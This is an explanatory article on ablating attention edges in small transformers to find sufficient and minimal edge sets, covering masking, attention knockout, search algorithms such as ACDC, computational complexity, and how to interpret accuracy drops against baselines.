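# Ablating Attention Weights to Find the Edges a Small Transformer Needs

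## Attention edges and what it means for a task to need them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits or other symbols), and attention is the only part of it that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. In attention ablation, a researcher studies this movement by cutting some of the links that carry information between positions in a trained transformer and measuring how much worse the model then does its task. On a small model with a simple task, repeated cutting leaves a short list of links that still lets the model work. Researchers disagree about what such a list proves about how the model reaches its answers.

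### Where a head reads and what it copies

The model turns the token at each position in the sequence into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it, but the stream itself does no processing. A typical layer has a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the stream.

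For every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all three of them vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper in which Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, gives the rest in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key vector. The product of Q and K holds one score for each pair of positions. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in each row are non-negative and add up to one. The entry $A_{ij}$ of the result is the attention weight, the share of its attention that position i (the query) gives to position j (the key). In a causal transformer, the type used to predict the next token, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

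Elhage and colleagues rewrite the output of a head so that two separate operations become visible:

$$h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position j, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Queries and keys determine the weights $A_{ij}$, and therefore where the head reads. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from there. Even if $A_{ij}$ is close to one, the head copies almost nothing from position j when $W_O W_V x_j$ is close to zero.

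Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, built a model small enough to watch this happen. It has one layer, one head and vectors of only two numbers, and it takes eight tokens at a time from a vocabulary of twelve, consisting of the integers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After every plus sign it must output the most recent even number. Twelve tokens in eight positions make 96 combinations, so every query, key and value fits on a flat plot. In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + the correct output is 6. The query of the final plus sign scores higher with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd ones, and higher with later positions than with earlier ones, so the 6 gets the largest weight. The value vector of the 6 then shifts the vector at the plus sign into the region of the plane where the output layer predicts a 6. The plus sign's vector already lies in the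 part of the plane reserved for even numbers, so the head only has to supply which even number to output.

### Naming and counting edges

An attention edge is one entry of one head's attention pattern. L2(4,2) is the edge in layer 2 through which query position 4 reads from key position 2. If a layer has several heads, the notation must also name the head. Mahajne and Moldwin number positions from 0, so in the example above, the edge that fetches the 6 is L1(7,4).

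In a causal model, the first position can read one key, the second can read two, and so on, so a head has n(n+1)/2 edges on a sequence of n tokens. A model with L layers of H heads therefore has L × H × n(n+1)/2 edges. The plus-sign model has 36. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) trains a larger transformer that takes a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and outputs the digit at that position of N written in base B. With 10 layers, 12 heads per layer and 13 tokens, it has 10 × 12 × 91 = 10,920 edges.

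That figure is an upper bound. The last two of the 13 tokens are the second answer digit and an end marker, and the answer is already settled by the time they appear. Only the other 11 positions can influence it, which leaves 7,920 edges. In the final layer, only edges into the two positions that produce the answer digits can matter, because no later layer can use what the other positions receive.

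Edges also combine across layers, so one position can reach another indirectly. If L1(2,1) copies something about token 1 into position 2, L2(4,2) can pass it on to position 4 without an edge between 4 and 1. Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, treat the positions at each layer as the nodes of a layered graph, where the residual stream links every position to itself in the next layer without an attention edge. Every token that affects the answer needs a path through this graph to the position where the model gives the answer, which limits how small a sufficient set of edges can be. In the digit task, the three digits of N, the two of B and the one of D all matter for some inputs. Each must send out at least one edge, so no set of fewer than six can solve the whole task.

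Much other research on circuits (the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour) uses "edge" in a different sense. The nodes in its graphs are components such as heads, and an edge joins one head's output to a later head's input. This builds on the "virtual weights" of Elhage and colleagues, which are the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix. Cutting a component edge removes one earlier head's contribution from a later head's input, whereas cutting an attention edge stops a head from reading one position, regardless of which components produced the information there. A 10-layer, 12-head model has 6,480 pairs of heads in different layers, or 19,440 connections if the later head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. These numbers don't depend on sequence length.

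Some studies also bundle attention edges into routes. Darade and Thorat's "layer-edge" is a query-key pair at one layer with no head specified, so it covers twelve attention edges. Their "relation" does not specify the layer either, and covers 120.

### Why a heat map of the weights is not enough

In three 2019 papers, researchers debated whether a heat map of the attention weights shows which edges matter, without cutting any. They mostly studied recurrent networks with one layer of attention on top. A recurrent network is an older design that reads a text word by word and carries a running state.

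Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weight on each word with two measures of how much the word affects the output, one based on gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes) and one on deleting the word. Agreement was poor, and for the recurrent models the average rank correlation with the gradient measure was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also searched for alternative weights that don't change the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights focused on the word "waste" and the alternative weights focused on "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times.

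Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closer to edge ablation. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the classification of a document changed. In the networks they report most fully, removing the single largest weight did not change the decision for more than 84% of test documents on each of four datasets. They then measured how many weights they had to remove to flip the decision. Because the number of subsets grows exponentially, they removed weights in ranked order instead of trying every subset. Sixteen of their models had an encoder, a stage that mixes neighbouring words before attention. In ten of these, ranking by gradient flipped the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention weight for over half the test documents.

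Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, separately for each input, in a network whose other parameters had been learned together with the original weights. Attention may also offer one explanation among several, so finding a second set of weights does not make the first meaningless. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention, they succeeded, but the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They also added a control that any ablation study could use, which was to fix all attention weights to be equal. A classifier of news articles then had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention. A heat map can't explain much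 on such a task, because the model barely needs learned attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the poor correlations, though, and contested only the swapped weights. So for these recurrent models, the size of a weight is a weak guide to its importance. It is less clear from the experiments alone whether this holds for transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the positions of Jain and Wallace and of Wiegreffe and Pinter rest primarily on experiments, and Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention.

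How attention works gives a better reason for doubt. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was at fault because it blends the words together before attention weighs them. With a simple encoder that kept words apart, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A transformer also blends words, since from its second layer on, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how the field moved from looking at heat maps to intervening on the model, mostly by switching off whole heads. Switching off a head removes all its edges at once, while edge ablation can remove them one at a time.

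### The tests, and what "need" means

Ablation means removing part of a model's computation, or replacing it with an uninformative value, and measuring what changes. A common way to remove an attention weight is masking, which sets the weight to zero and increases the others in its row so that the row still sums to 1. Patching instead swaps in a value that the model computed on a different input. In the digit task, take N = 255 and B = 16. The right answer is 15 for D = 1 and 00 for D = 2. Darade and Thorat would run both prompts, then rerun the first with the answer positions using the D digit's keys and values from the second. If the output changes to 00, the attention from the answer positions to the D digit controls which digit the model outputs.

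Let E be the set of all edges, and let acc(S) be the model's accuracy when only the edges in S remain. Let ε be the largest loss of accuracy the researcher will tolerate.

The single-removal test cuts only one edge e. By this test, the task needs e if acc(E) − acc(E without e) is greater than ε. The keep-only test cuts every edge outside a chosen set S. If acc(S) is at least acc(E) − ε, then S is a sufficient set. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its edges leaves it insufficient. A minimum set is a sufficient set with the fewest edges, and several may tie. Every minimum set is minimal, but there can be many larger minimal sets.

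A small example shows why these need separate names. Suppose position 4 must receive the digit at position 2, which can arrive either directly over L1(4,2) or in two steps over L1(3,2) and L2(4,3). Either path is enough alone, so the direct edge and the two-edge path are both minimal sets, and the direct edge is also the minimum. Removing any one of the three edges leaves one path intact, so by the single-removal test the task needs none of them. This kind of redundancy is common enough that Kadem and Zheng count it among the main weaknesses of removal tests.

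An edge can also fail the single-removal test without belonging to every sufficient set, because cutting more edges may undo the damage. For example, if one edge brings in misleading information and a second cancels it, cutting only the second does damage, but cutting both does none.

Whether a set of edges counts as sufficient can depend on how much accuracy loss is tolerated. Darade and Thorat's full model answers 99.83% of held-out questions correctly, and 93.40% with only about a fifth of its layer-edges. That set is sufficient if a loss of seven percentage points is acceptable, but not if the limit is five. They call it sufficient and explicitly do not claim that it is minimal or unique. Serrano and Smith's decision-flipping sets differ from minimum sets because they contain the fewest weights that must be removed to change a decision, rather than the fewest that must be kept to preserve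 performance.

Which edges a task needs also depends on the set of inputs. For the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, one edge fetches the final answer. Over all sequences, the last even number before a plus sign can be at any earlier position. To never make a mistake, the plus-sign model would need all 28 edges that lead back to an earlier position, and only the eight that connect a position to itself could be removed. A search with a tolerance of one percentage point could also drop the edge from position 7 back to position 0. That edge matters only when the six tokens between those positions are all odd, which happens for less than one in a thousand final plus signs at the rates Mahajne and Moldwin use to generate sequences. Edge sets are easier to interpret when each position has a fixed role, as in the digit task, where Darade and Thorat test with N, B and D always in the same order.

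### Why the models are small

Small models on invented tasks make these tests cleaner. The digit task has 1,000 possible numbers and 29 bases, which gives 29,000 pairs with a few digit positions each, so a computer can list them all. When accuracy is near 100%, nearly every error after a cut comes from the cut. The correct procedure is also known. It divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. Darade and Thorat chose arithmetic because the relations between parts of a prompt in language or vision are rarely specified precisely enough to write down a candidate algorithm. Even when the algorithm for a task is known, the model may not use it.

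Small models are also quick to retrain. Mahajne and Moldwin's takes 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, so a researcher can check whether a second model with a different seed (the random starting point of training) relies on the same edges. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed only one seed, which they list as a limitation, while Darade and Thorat trained three. Small models also have few enough edges to study. A single head reading a text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 edges, about 46 times as many as the entire digit model.

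## How edges are removed and how the smallest set is searched for

An invented model with 20 edges is small enough that its edges can be removed by hand. It has two layers of one head each and reads four tokens. The input is either A B C A or A B C B, with equal frequency. The model must find the earlier copy of the last token and output the token that followed it, so the answer is B for A B C A and C for A B C B.

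In layer 1, each position attends to the position before it and stores that token as its predecessor. In layer 2, attention from position 4 determines the output, which is the token that receives the most attention. Before normalisation, the weights on positions 1 to 4 are (1, 1, 6, 3), but the model multiplies a position's weight by 40 if its stored predecessor matches the last token. For A B C A, position 2 has A as its predecessor, so the weights become (1, 40, 6, 3) and the output is B. For A B C B, position 3 has B as its predecessor, so the weights become (1, 1, 240, 3) and the output is C.

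The intact model uses four edges. L1(2,1) and L1(3,2) record the predecessors of B and C, and L2(4,2) and L2(4,3) bring those two tokens to position 4. L1(4,3) also records a predecessor, but the model doesn't use it because that predecessor, C, is never the last token. Each layer has 10 edges, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible subsets.

### What takes the place of a removed weight

Suppose position 4 in some head has the attention weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), and a researcher wants to cut the edge to position 3. The simplest way is plain zeroing, which sets that weight to zero after the softmax. This removes the term $A_{43}W_OW_Vx_3$ from the head's output and leaves the other terms unchanged. The row now sums to 0.4, whereas it always sums to 1 when the model runs normally.

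Masking instead sets the edge's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which then rescales the rest of the row:

$$A'_{ik}=\frac{A_{ik}}{1-A_{ij}}\qquad (k\neq j)$$

The row becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0, 0.25), with each surviving weight 2.5 times its old size. If the removed edge had held 99% of the attention, the other weights would grow a hundredfold, and the head's entire output would come from positions that had together received only 1% of its attention. A drop in accuracy after masking can therefore come from the missing information or from the extra weight on the remaining positions.

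Other operations replace the whole row. The table applies each operation to the same head. The values for the average row and the row from another input are illustrative.

| Operation | Row for position 4 | What the head can still pass on |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | Everything |
| Zeroing after the softmax | (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1) | The other positions, at their old strength |
| Masking before the softmax | (0.25, 0.5, 0, 0.25) | The other positions, at greater strength |
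| Uniform row | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | An equal blend of all positions |
| Identity row | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Only what position 4 already holds |
| Dataset-average row | (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | This input's content, from the places the head usually reads |
| Row from another input | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | This input's content, from the places another input calls for |
| One-hot row | (0, 1, 0, 0) | One position, which the researcher picks |

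Wiegreffe and Pinter used uniform rows as a control to check whether a task needs learned attention at all. An identity row stops all movement between positions in that head but doesn't switch the head off, because its value and output matrices still act on the position's own vector.

A dataset-average row contains the mean of each attention weight over many inputs. Averaging preserves attention patterns that depend on position, such as attending to the previous token, and removes whatever depends on the current input's tokens. It makes more sense in the digit task, where every position has a fixed role, than in the plus-sign task.

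Replacing an attention row with the row from another input shows whether the attention pattern decides the answer. In the 20-edge model, a researcher can save position 4's layer 2 row for A B C A and for A B C B, then swap them. The model then outputs C for A B C A and B for A B C B, so accuracy falls to 0%.

A one-hot row tests a specific guess about where a head needs to attend. For the plus-sign model, the researcher would put all of the plus sign's attention on the most recent even number. If accuracy doesn't drop, attending only to that number is sufficient, although the trained head may spread its attention more widely.

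Researchers can also leave an edge in place but replace what it carries with something uninformative. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* with Gemma-2 2B, a Google language model that had to infer a task from a few worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. To ablate the edge from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B receives from A with ones from a corrupted prompt, in which random words stand in for the examples. Every other position still received A's original keys and values. The corrupted prompt has the same separators and number of tokens, so the edge still conveys that the prompt is a list of pairs, but not which pairs.

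Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer replacement values from another input because zeros and averages can both push a network into internal states that no real input produces. The network's behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works. The choice of replacement can change which edges a search keeps.

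### When a row has no edges left

A keep-only test often cuts every edge into some position. Plain zeroing still works in this case, since the head then adds nothing at that position. Masking fails because every score in the row is minus infinity, so the softmax divides zero by zero and the resulting error value spreads through the later layers.

Some code avoids the error by using a large but finite negative number instead, such as the −10^9 that Darade and Thorat use. That works as long as at least one edge in the row remains. If every edge is removed, all the scores are equal, and the softmax makes the position that should have been cut off attend equally to every position. If the code also uses −10^9 to hide later tokens, the position attends to those too, which must never happen in a causal model.

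A simple fix is either to set the head's output at that position to zero or to keep the edge from each position to itself, as Bakalova and colleagues always do. With masking, if the self-edge is the only edge left in its row, it receives all the attention and the row becomes an identity row. The head may then write far more of the position's own vector into the residual stream than it did in the intact model.

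### Attention knockout

Masking of attention edges in language models goes back to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who named it attention knockout. They studied how two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". A causal model already has a mask M, which it adds to the scores and which is minus infinity for every later position. Geva and colleagues put extra entries into this mask. To stop position r from reading position c at layer ℓ, they set

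$$M^{\ell,j}_{rc}=-\infty\quad\text{for every head } j$$

and they do so over a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They moved the window up through the model and measured the probability of the original answer each time. When the last position could not read the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle to upper layers, the probability fell by up to 60%. When it could not read the other words, the probability fell by 35% to 45%, and this happened at earlier layers.

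This kind of knockout removes a whole route rather than one edge. It can show that the last position needs to attend directly to the subject somewhere within nine layers, but not which head or layer is responsible. It also leaves indirect paths through other positions open.

Later studies use windows of different sizes. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blocked three layers at a time in models that read images and text, and found that accurate instruction following relied more on routes into the instruction's tokens than on direct routes into the answer. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) used nine layers. This window covered 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models and did much more damage there than in larger ones, so the effects of equal-sized windows are not directly comparable across models.

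Endy and colleagues also applied the method to Mamba, a recurrent architecture with no softmax. A matrix can still describe how strongly each token influences each later one, and for Mamba-1 they set single entries of this matrix to zero. This does not increase any other entry, so "knockout" means zeroing in Mamba-1 and masking in GPT-2.

### Recomputing later attention or freezing it

Cutting an edge in layer 1 changes the vectors from which layer 2 computes its queries and keys. The researcher can then let the model recompute all later attention patterns, as happens by default in attention knockout, or make it reuse the patterns saved from the intact run.

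Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tested whether particular heads make language models worse at predicting human reading times. They zeroed the weights of one head at a time and kept the original attention patterns of all the others, so the effect they measured could not come from changes in the other heads' attention.

However, freezing hides edges that work by steering later attention. In the 20-edge model, L1(2,1) has only this effect. If a researcher cuts it and lets layer 2 recompute its attention, the attention for A B C A falls back to (1, 1, 6, 3), the model outputs C, and accuracy over the two sequences drops to 50%. With frozen patterns, the attention stays at (1, 40, 6, 3) and accuracy at 100%.

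A search with frozen patterns would therefore discard both layer 1 edges and find L2(4,2) and L2(4,3) sufficient, with 100% accuracy. But with only those two edges, the model cannot do the task when it recomputes its attention. It outputs C for both sequences and scores 50%. The frozen pattern already contained the answer because the layer 1 edges had helped compute it in the intact run.

Recomputing the attention patterns is the better default when the aim is to find a sufficient set of edges. A second run with frozen patterns is still useful, because an edge that matters with recomputed patterns but not with frozen ones must act by changing later attention.

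### Searching for a sufficient set

The search with the fewest runs cuts each edge once and puts it back. In the 20-edge model this takes 20 runs, using plain zeroing and recomputed patterns. Removing L1(2,1), L2(4,2) or L2(4,3) reduces accuracy to 50%. Removing L1(3,2) leaves it at 100%, because C already has the most attention without the factor of 40, though its lead shrinks considerably. Removing any of the other 16 edges also leaves accuracy at 100%. A keep-only test confirms that L1(2,1), L2(4,2) and L2(4,3) together reach 100%, so three edges are enough, although the intact model uses four.

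Testing edges by removing them one at a time worked here because no two edges can replace each other. When two edges can, removing either one alone does no harm, so both are judged unnecessary, and the remaining edges fail the test in which only they are kept.

#### Backward elimination

Backward elimination starts with all edges and tests them one at a time in some order. If accuracy stays within the tolerance without an edge, the search removes it permanently before testing the next one. Otherwise, it puts the edge back. This keeps the search from removing both of two interchangeable edges, because once one is gone, the other becomes necessary and stays.

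Conmy and colleagues automated this in an algorithm called ACDC, which works from the output towards the input. Its edges join components such as heads, but the same procedure applies to attention edges. ACDC measures the KL divergence D, which is how far the reduced model's output probabilities lie from those of the full model G. It drops edge e from the current set H if

$$D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

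Conmy and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The threshold τ limits the damage from each cut but not the total, so a hundred cuts that each do slightly less than τ of damage can add up to almost 100τ. A researcher who wants a guaranteed level of accuracy has to compare each reduced set with the full model, not just with the previous step.

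The order in which edges are tested can also change the result. In the earlier example of a digit with two ways to reach position 4, a search that first tries removing the direct edge L1(4,2) ends with the two-step path over L1(3,2) and L2(4,3). If it first tries removing L1(3,2), it ends with the direct edge alone. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

One pass through the edges does not always reach a minimal set, because a cut late in the pass may make an edge unnecessary that the search had decided to keep. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish a single pass from a search that repeats until every remaining part is essential. The repeated search always ends at a set from which no single part can go, but even that set can be far too large. They illustrate the problem with six components whose outputs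 the network combines by exclusive or (XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1):

$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad 0$$

Duplicates cancel, so the total is $x_2$, and the first component alone would be enough. Backward elimination can drop the component that is always 0, but after that, removing any one of the other five changes the result. It therefore stops with five components, whatever order it tries them in.

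This happens because adding a component to a sufficient set can make the set fail. Hadad and colleagues call sufficiency monotonic if additions never do that, and they prove that a single pass then finds a set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. Suppose the search kept an edge because the current set failed without it. If some smaller set without that edge worked, adding the other edges back could not break it, so the current set would also have worked without the edge.

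Real models don't always meet this condition, because a model with more connections can perform worse than one with fewer. Endy and colleagues found that in Mamba-1, removing the final token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1.

The 20-edge model meets this condition under plain zeroing. Every set with 100% accuracy contains L1(2,1), L2(4,2) and L2(4,3), and adding any combination of the other 17 edges to these three keeps accuracy at 100%. There are therefore 2^17 = 131,072 sufficient sets, and backward elimination ends with the same three edges regardless of the order in which it tests edges.

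#### Growing a set from the output

A search can also begin at the position that gives the answer and work backwards. It cuts each edge into that position in turn and keeps those whose removal lowers accuracy. It then moves down one layer and tests the edges into the source positions of the edges it kept. It also tests the edges into the answer position at every layer, because the residual stream carries that position's earlier contents forward. Darade and Thorat use this type of search on the digit task, testing routes instead of single edges.

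In the 20-edge model, the search tests four edges in layer 2 and keeps L2(4,2) and L2(4,3). It then tests the nine layer 1 edges into positions 2, 3 and 4, and keeps only L1(2,1). This takes 13 tests instead of 20, because the other seven edges lead to places that don't affect the output. Every edge it keeps lies on a path to the answer. But each test removes one edge from an otherwise intact model, so the search can miss two interchangeable edges, just as single removals do.

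Bakalova and colleagues started from a hypothesis that earlier research had suggested: Gemma combines each example's input with its output, then gathers the results at the end of the prompt. They kept the edges needed for this process, self-edges, and edges supporting the written answer, and ablated the rest. The model kept at least 85% of its full accuracy on three of five tasks but fell below 60% on the other two. The researchers then added edges back in groups, such as all edges from one example's input to a later example's input, to find the simplest set that recovered 90% of full accuracy. With ten examples in the prompt, the chosen sets reached that level on all five tasks. This method needs few runs, but it can only find sets made from groups of edges that the researcher thought to try.

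#### Ranking by estimated effect and learned masks

When there are too many edges to cut one by one, gradients can estimate all the effects together. If L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), removing a weight changes it by roughly

$$\Delta L\approx -A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge on one input. The researcher averages the estimates over inputs, ranks the edges and keeps the top k. The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the intact model, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as cutting an edge completely. For example, when one key holds nearly all of a head's attention, small changes in the attention scores barely change the attention weights. An earlier edge that directs this attention can then have a gradient near zero, even if the head fails without that edge.

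*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out another weakness of ranking edges separately, which is that the top k edges may not connect to each other. An edge that brings information to a position is useless if no edge carries it onward. For models with more than 160 million parameters, a gradient ranking kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, whereas ACDC kept 79% to 99% with sets of the same size. These were edges between components, but sets of attention edges can also be disconnected. Bakalova and colleagues limited the problem by first identifying the pairs of positions with direct ablation, then using gradients only to find the layers and heads involved.

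Learned masks treat the search as a training problem. Each edge gets a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1 that sets how far it is open, and the model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$L(m)+\lambda\sum_e m_e$$

where a larger λ closes more edges. Because all the numbers change together, this method can find combinations that one-by-one cutting misses. At the end, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1. The set then needs a fresh keep-only test, since the trained solution may have relied on edges that were half open.

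Conmy and colleagues adapted a ranking method and a learned-mask method and compared them with ACDC on five tasks where researchers had already worked out a circuit. ACDC matched the known circuit best on three, but it failed at some settings, and Conmy and colleagues do not consider it robust.

### Searching on one split and testing on another

A search makes hundreds or thousands of decisions based on accuracy over a limited sample, and it removes any edge that doesn't improve accuracy on that sample. The final set therefore tends to perform better on those examples than on new ones. In the plus-sign model, so few sequences need the edge from position 7 back to position 0 that a sample of 500 has a better than even chance of including none of them. If it includes none, even a search that allows no drop in accuracy would remove the edge.

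The usual precaution is to search on one split of the data, fix the set of edges, and run the keep-only test once on a different split. Darade and Thorat did this separately for each of their three trained models. Choosing the tolerance is also part of the search, so the researcher should do it before looking at the test split.

Even a separate split tests only the inputs it contains. Hadad and colleagues studied image classifiers, where small changes to a picture give endlessly many inputs. They ran backward elimination on samples, then checked whether each reduced network agreed with the full one on every picture in a small neighbourhood. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the reduced networks did, depending on the dataset. When they used a program that proves agreement across the whole neighbourhood before each cut, all the reduced networks agreed and were only slightly larger, but the average search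 time rose from less than a second to between three and fifty minutes. For a small task with a finite list of inputs, a researcher can get similar certainty by testing every input.

### Why the exact minimum is expensive

The only way to guarantee a minimum set is to test every subset or rule subsets out by proof. For the 20-edge model, testing every subset takes about a million quick tests. The digit model has 7,920 relevant edges, so the number of subsets has 2,385 digits.

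Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether an algorithm could avoid this explosion. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the feed-forward networks that also form part of a transformer, and looked for small sets of neurons that reproduce the output when all other neurons are set to zero. Deciding whether a set of a given size exists is NP-complete even for a single input. A computer can check a proposed set quickly, but nobody knows a method for finding a set that stays fast as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If the set must work on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a harder class, and even checking a proposed set is difficult.

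The problem remains hard when the network has only a few layers. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. These are worst-case results about neurons, so they do not prove that attention edges are equally hard to search or that any particular trained model is a bad case. They do make it unlikely that a quick greedy search finds the minimum every time, a point Adolfi and colleagues make about ACDC.

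Weaker goals take far fewer tests. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. A binary search finds one. With the edges in a fixed order, keeping all of them works and keeping none fails, so repeated halving must reach a point where adding one more edge turns a failing set into a working one. For the digit model this takes about 13 tests, though the resulting set can contain thousands of useless edges. One pass of backward elimination takes 7,920 tests. Repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed takes about 31 million tests in the worst case, where each pass removes only one edge.

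Hadad and colleagues describe a method that can sometimes find the true minimum with a manageable amount of computation. They look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal makes the full model fail. If sufficiency is monotonic, every sufficient set must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so the minimum is the smallest set that includes a member of each. In the 20-edge model, removing edges one at a time revealed three blocking sets of one edge each: L1(2,1), L2(4,2) and L2(4,3). Any sufficient set must contain all three, and the keep-only test showed that they are enough, so 21 tests instead of a million prove that three is the minimum.

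When paths are interchangeable, removing single edges finds no blocking sets, so the search has to cut pairs. In the earlier example, the model fails if it loses L1(4,2) together with either edge of the two-step path. The smallest set that includes an edge from each pair is L1(4,2) alone, which is the minimum. Hadad and colleagues stopped at blocking sets of three parts in their image classifiers. Stopping there gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum, and in some runs backward elimination had already reached that bound. In the digit model, cutting every pair of edges would take 31 million tests, and cutting every group of three would take about 83 billion.

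## How to read an accuracy drop and a pattern of errors

A search uses the accuracy after each cut only to decide whether to keep an edge. To work out what the edge was doing, a researcher also has to know how well a model could score without solving the task, and then look at the individual mistakes.

### What to compare the score with

In the 20-edge model, cutting L2(4,2) lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and the model completely loses the ability to tell A B C A from A B C B. It always outputs C, which still scores 50% because the two sequences are equally frequent. Random guessing among A, B and C would score 33%, so comparing the damaged model with that baseline makes it look better than it is. The best constant answer is a safer baseline, because a model with damaged attention may give the same answer for every input.

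The two baselines are much further apart in the digit task. There are 30 possible answers, from 00 to 29, so random guessing scores about 3%. For each N and B, Darade and Thorat ask for every digit of N and for one position beyond its highest digit, where the answer is 00. Zeros also occur inside numbers, especially in small bases, so always answering 00 scores 33% over the roughly 120,000 possible questions. A cut that lowers accuracy to 35% has destroyed nearly everything the model learned, even though 35% is about ten times the chance rate.

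A researcher can allow for this by subtracting the baseline b from both scores:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{acc(S)-b}{acc(E)-b}$$

By this measure, the one-fifth of layer-edges that scored 93.40% kept about 90% of the full model's performance, assuming 00 is as common in the test questions as in the full list. The baseline also differs between the two answer digits. The first digit is 0 whenever the answer is below ten, as it always is in bases up to ten, so a model can do well on that digit while having learned very little.

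Scores also vary between seeds. Darade and Thorat's three trained models scored 99.50%, 100% and 100%, so if a cut lowers one model's accuracy by half a point, the drop is no larger than the difference between seeds. The drop may still be real for that model, but it is weak evidence about how transformers in general solve the task. Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ a lot in how they reach their answers. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, Akhil P and Shaik (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options, four times with the same recipe. All four resulting models scored between 85.8% and 86.6%, but when an option's name contradicted its description, one followed the name on 48% of questions and another on 59%.

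The last source of variation is the test sample. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues cut a group of edges, and accuracy on 320 questions fell from 90.3% to 90.0%, a net loss of one question. The 95% interval for the change ran from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.6. They compared the two runs question by question. This is more precise than comparing two separate error bars because most questions have the same outcome in both runs, and only those whose outcome changes affect the difference in accuracy.

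### Which inputs break, and what the model answers instead

The table shows what happens when a researcher zeroes one edge in the 20-edge model and the model recomputes its later attention. The numbers in brackets are the attention weights on the correct token.

| Edge removed | Answer to A B C A (correct: B) | Answer to A B C B (correct: C) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B (0.80) | C (0.98) | 100% |
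| L1(2,1) | C (0.09) | C (0.98) | 50% |
| L1(3,2) | B (0.80) | C (0.55) | 100% |
| L2(4,2) | C (0) | C (0.98) | 50% |
| L2(4,3) | B (0.80) | B (0) | 50% |

Three of these cuts have the same accuracy but not the same errors. Without L2(4,2), the model fails only on A B C A and always answers C. Without L2(4,3), it fails only on A B C B and always answers B. Cutting L1(2,1) produces the same wrong answers as cutting L2(4,2), which is consistent with both edges lying on the path that makes B the answer to A B C A. But matching errors are weak evidence of a shared path, because this model answers C by default when no stored predecessor matches, so any cut that stops it from answering B will produce a C. The attention weights are more informative because they differ between the two cuts. Without L1(2,1), position 4 still attends a little to B, but nothing makes it favor B. Without L2(4,2), it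 can't attend to B at all.

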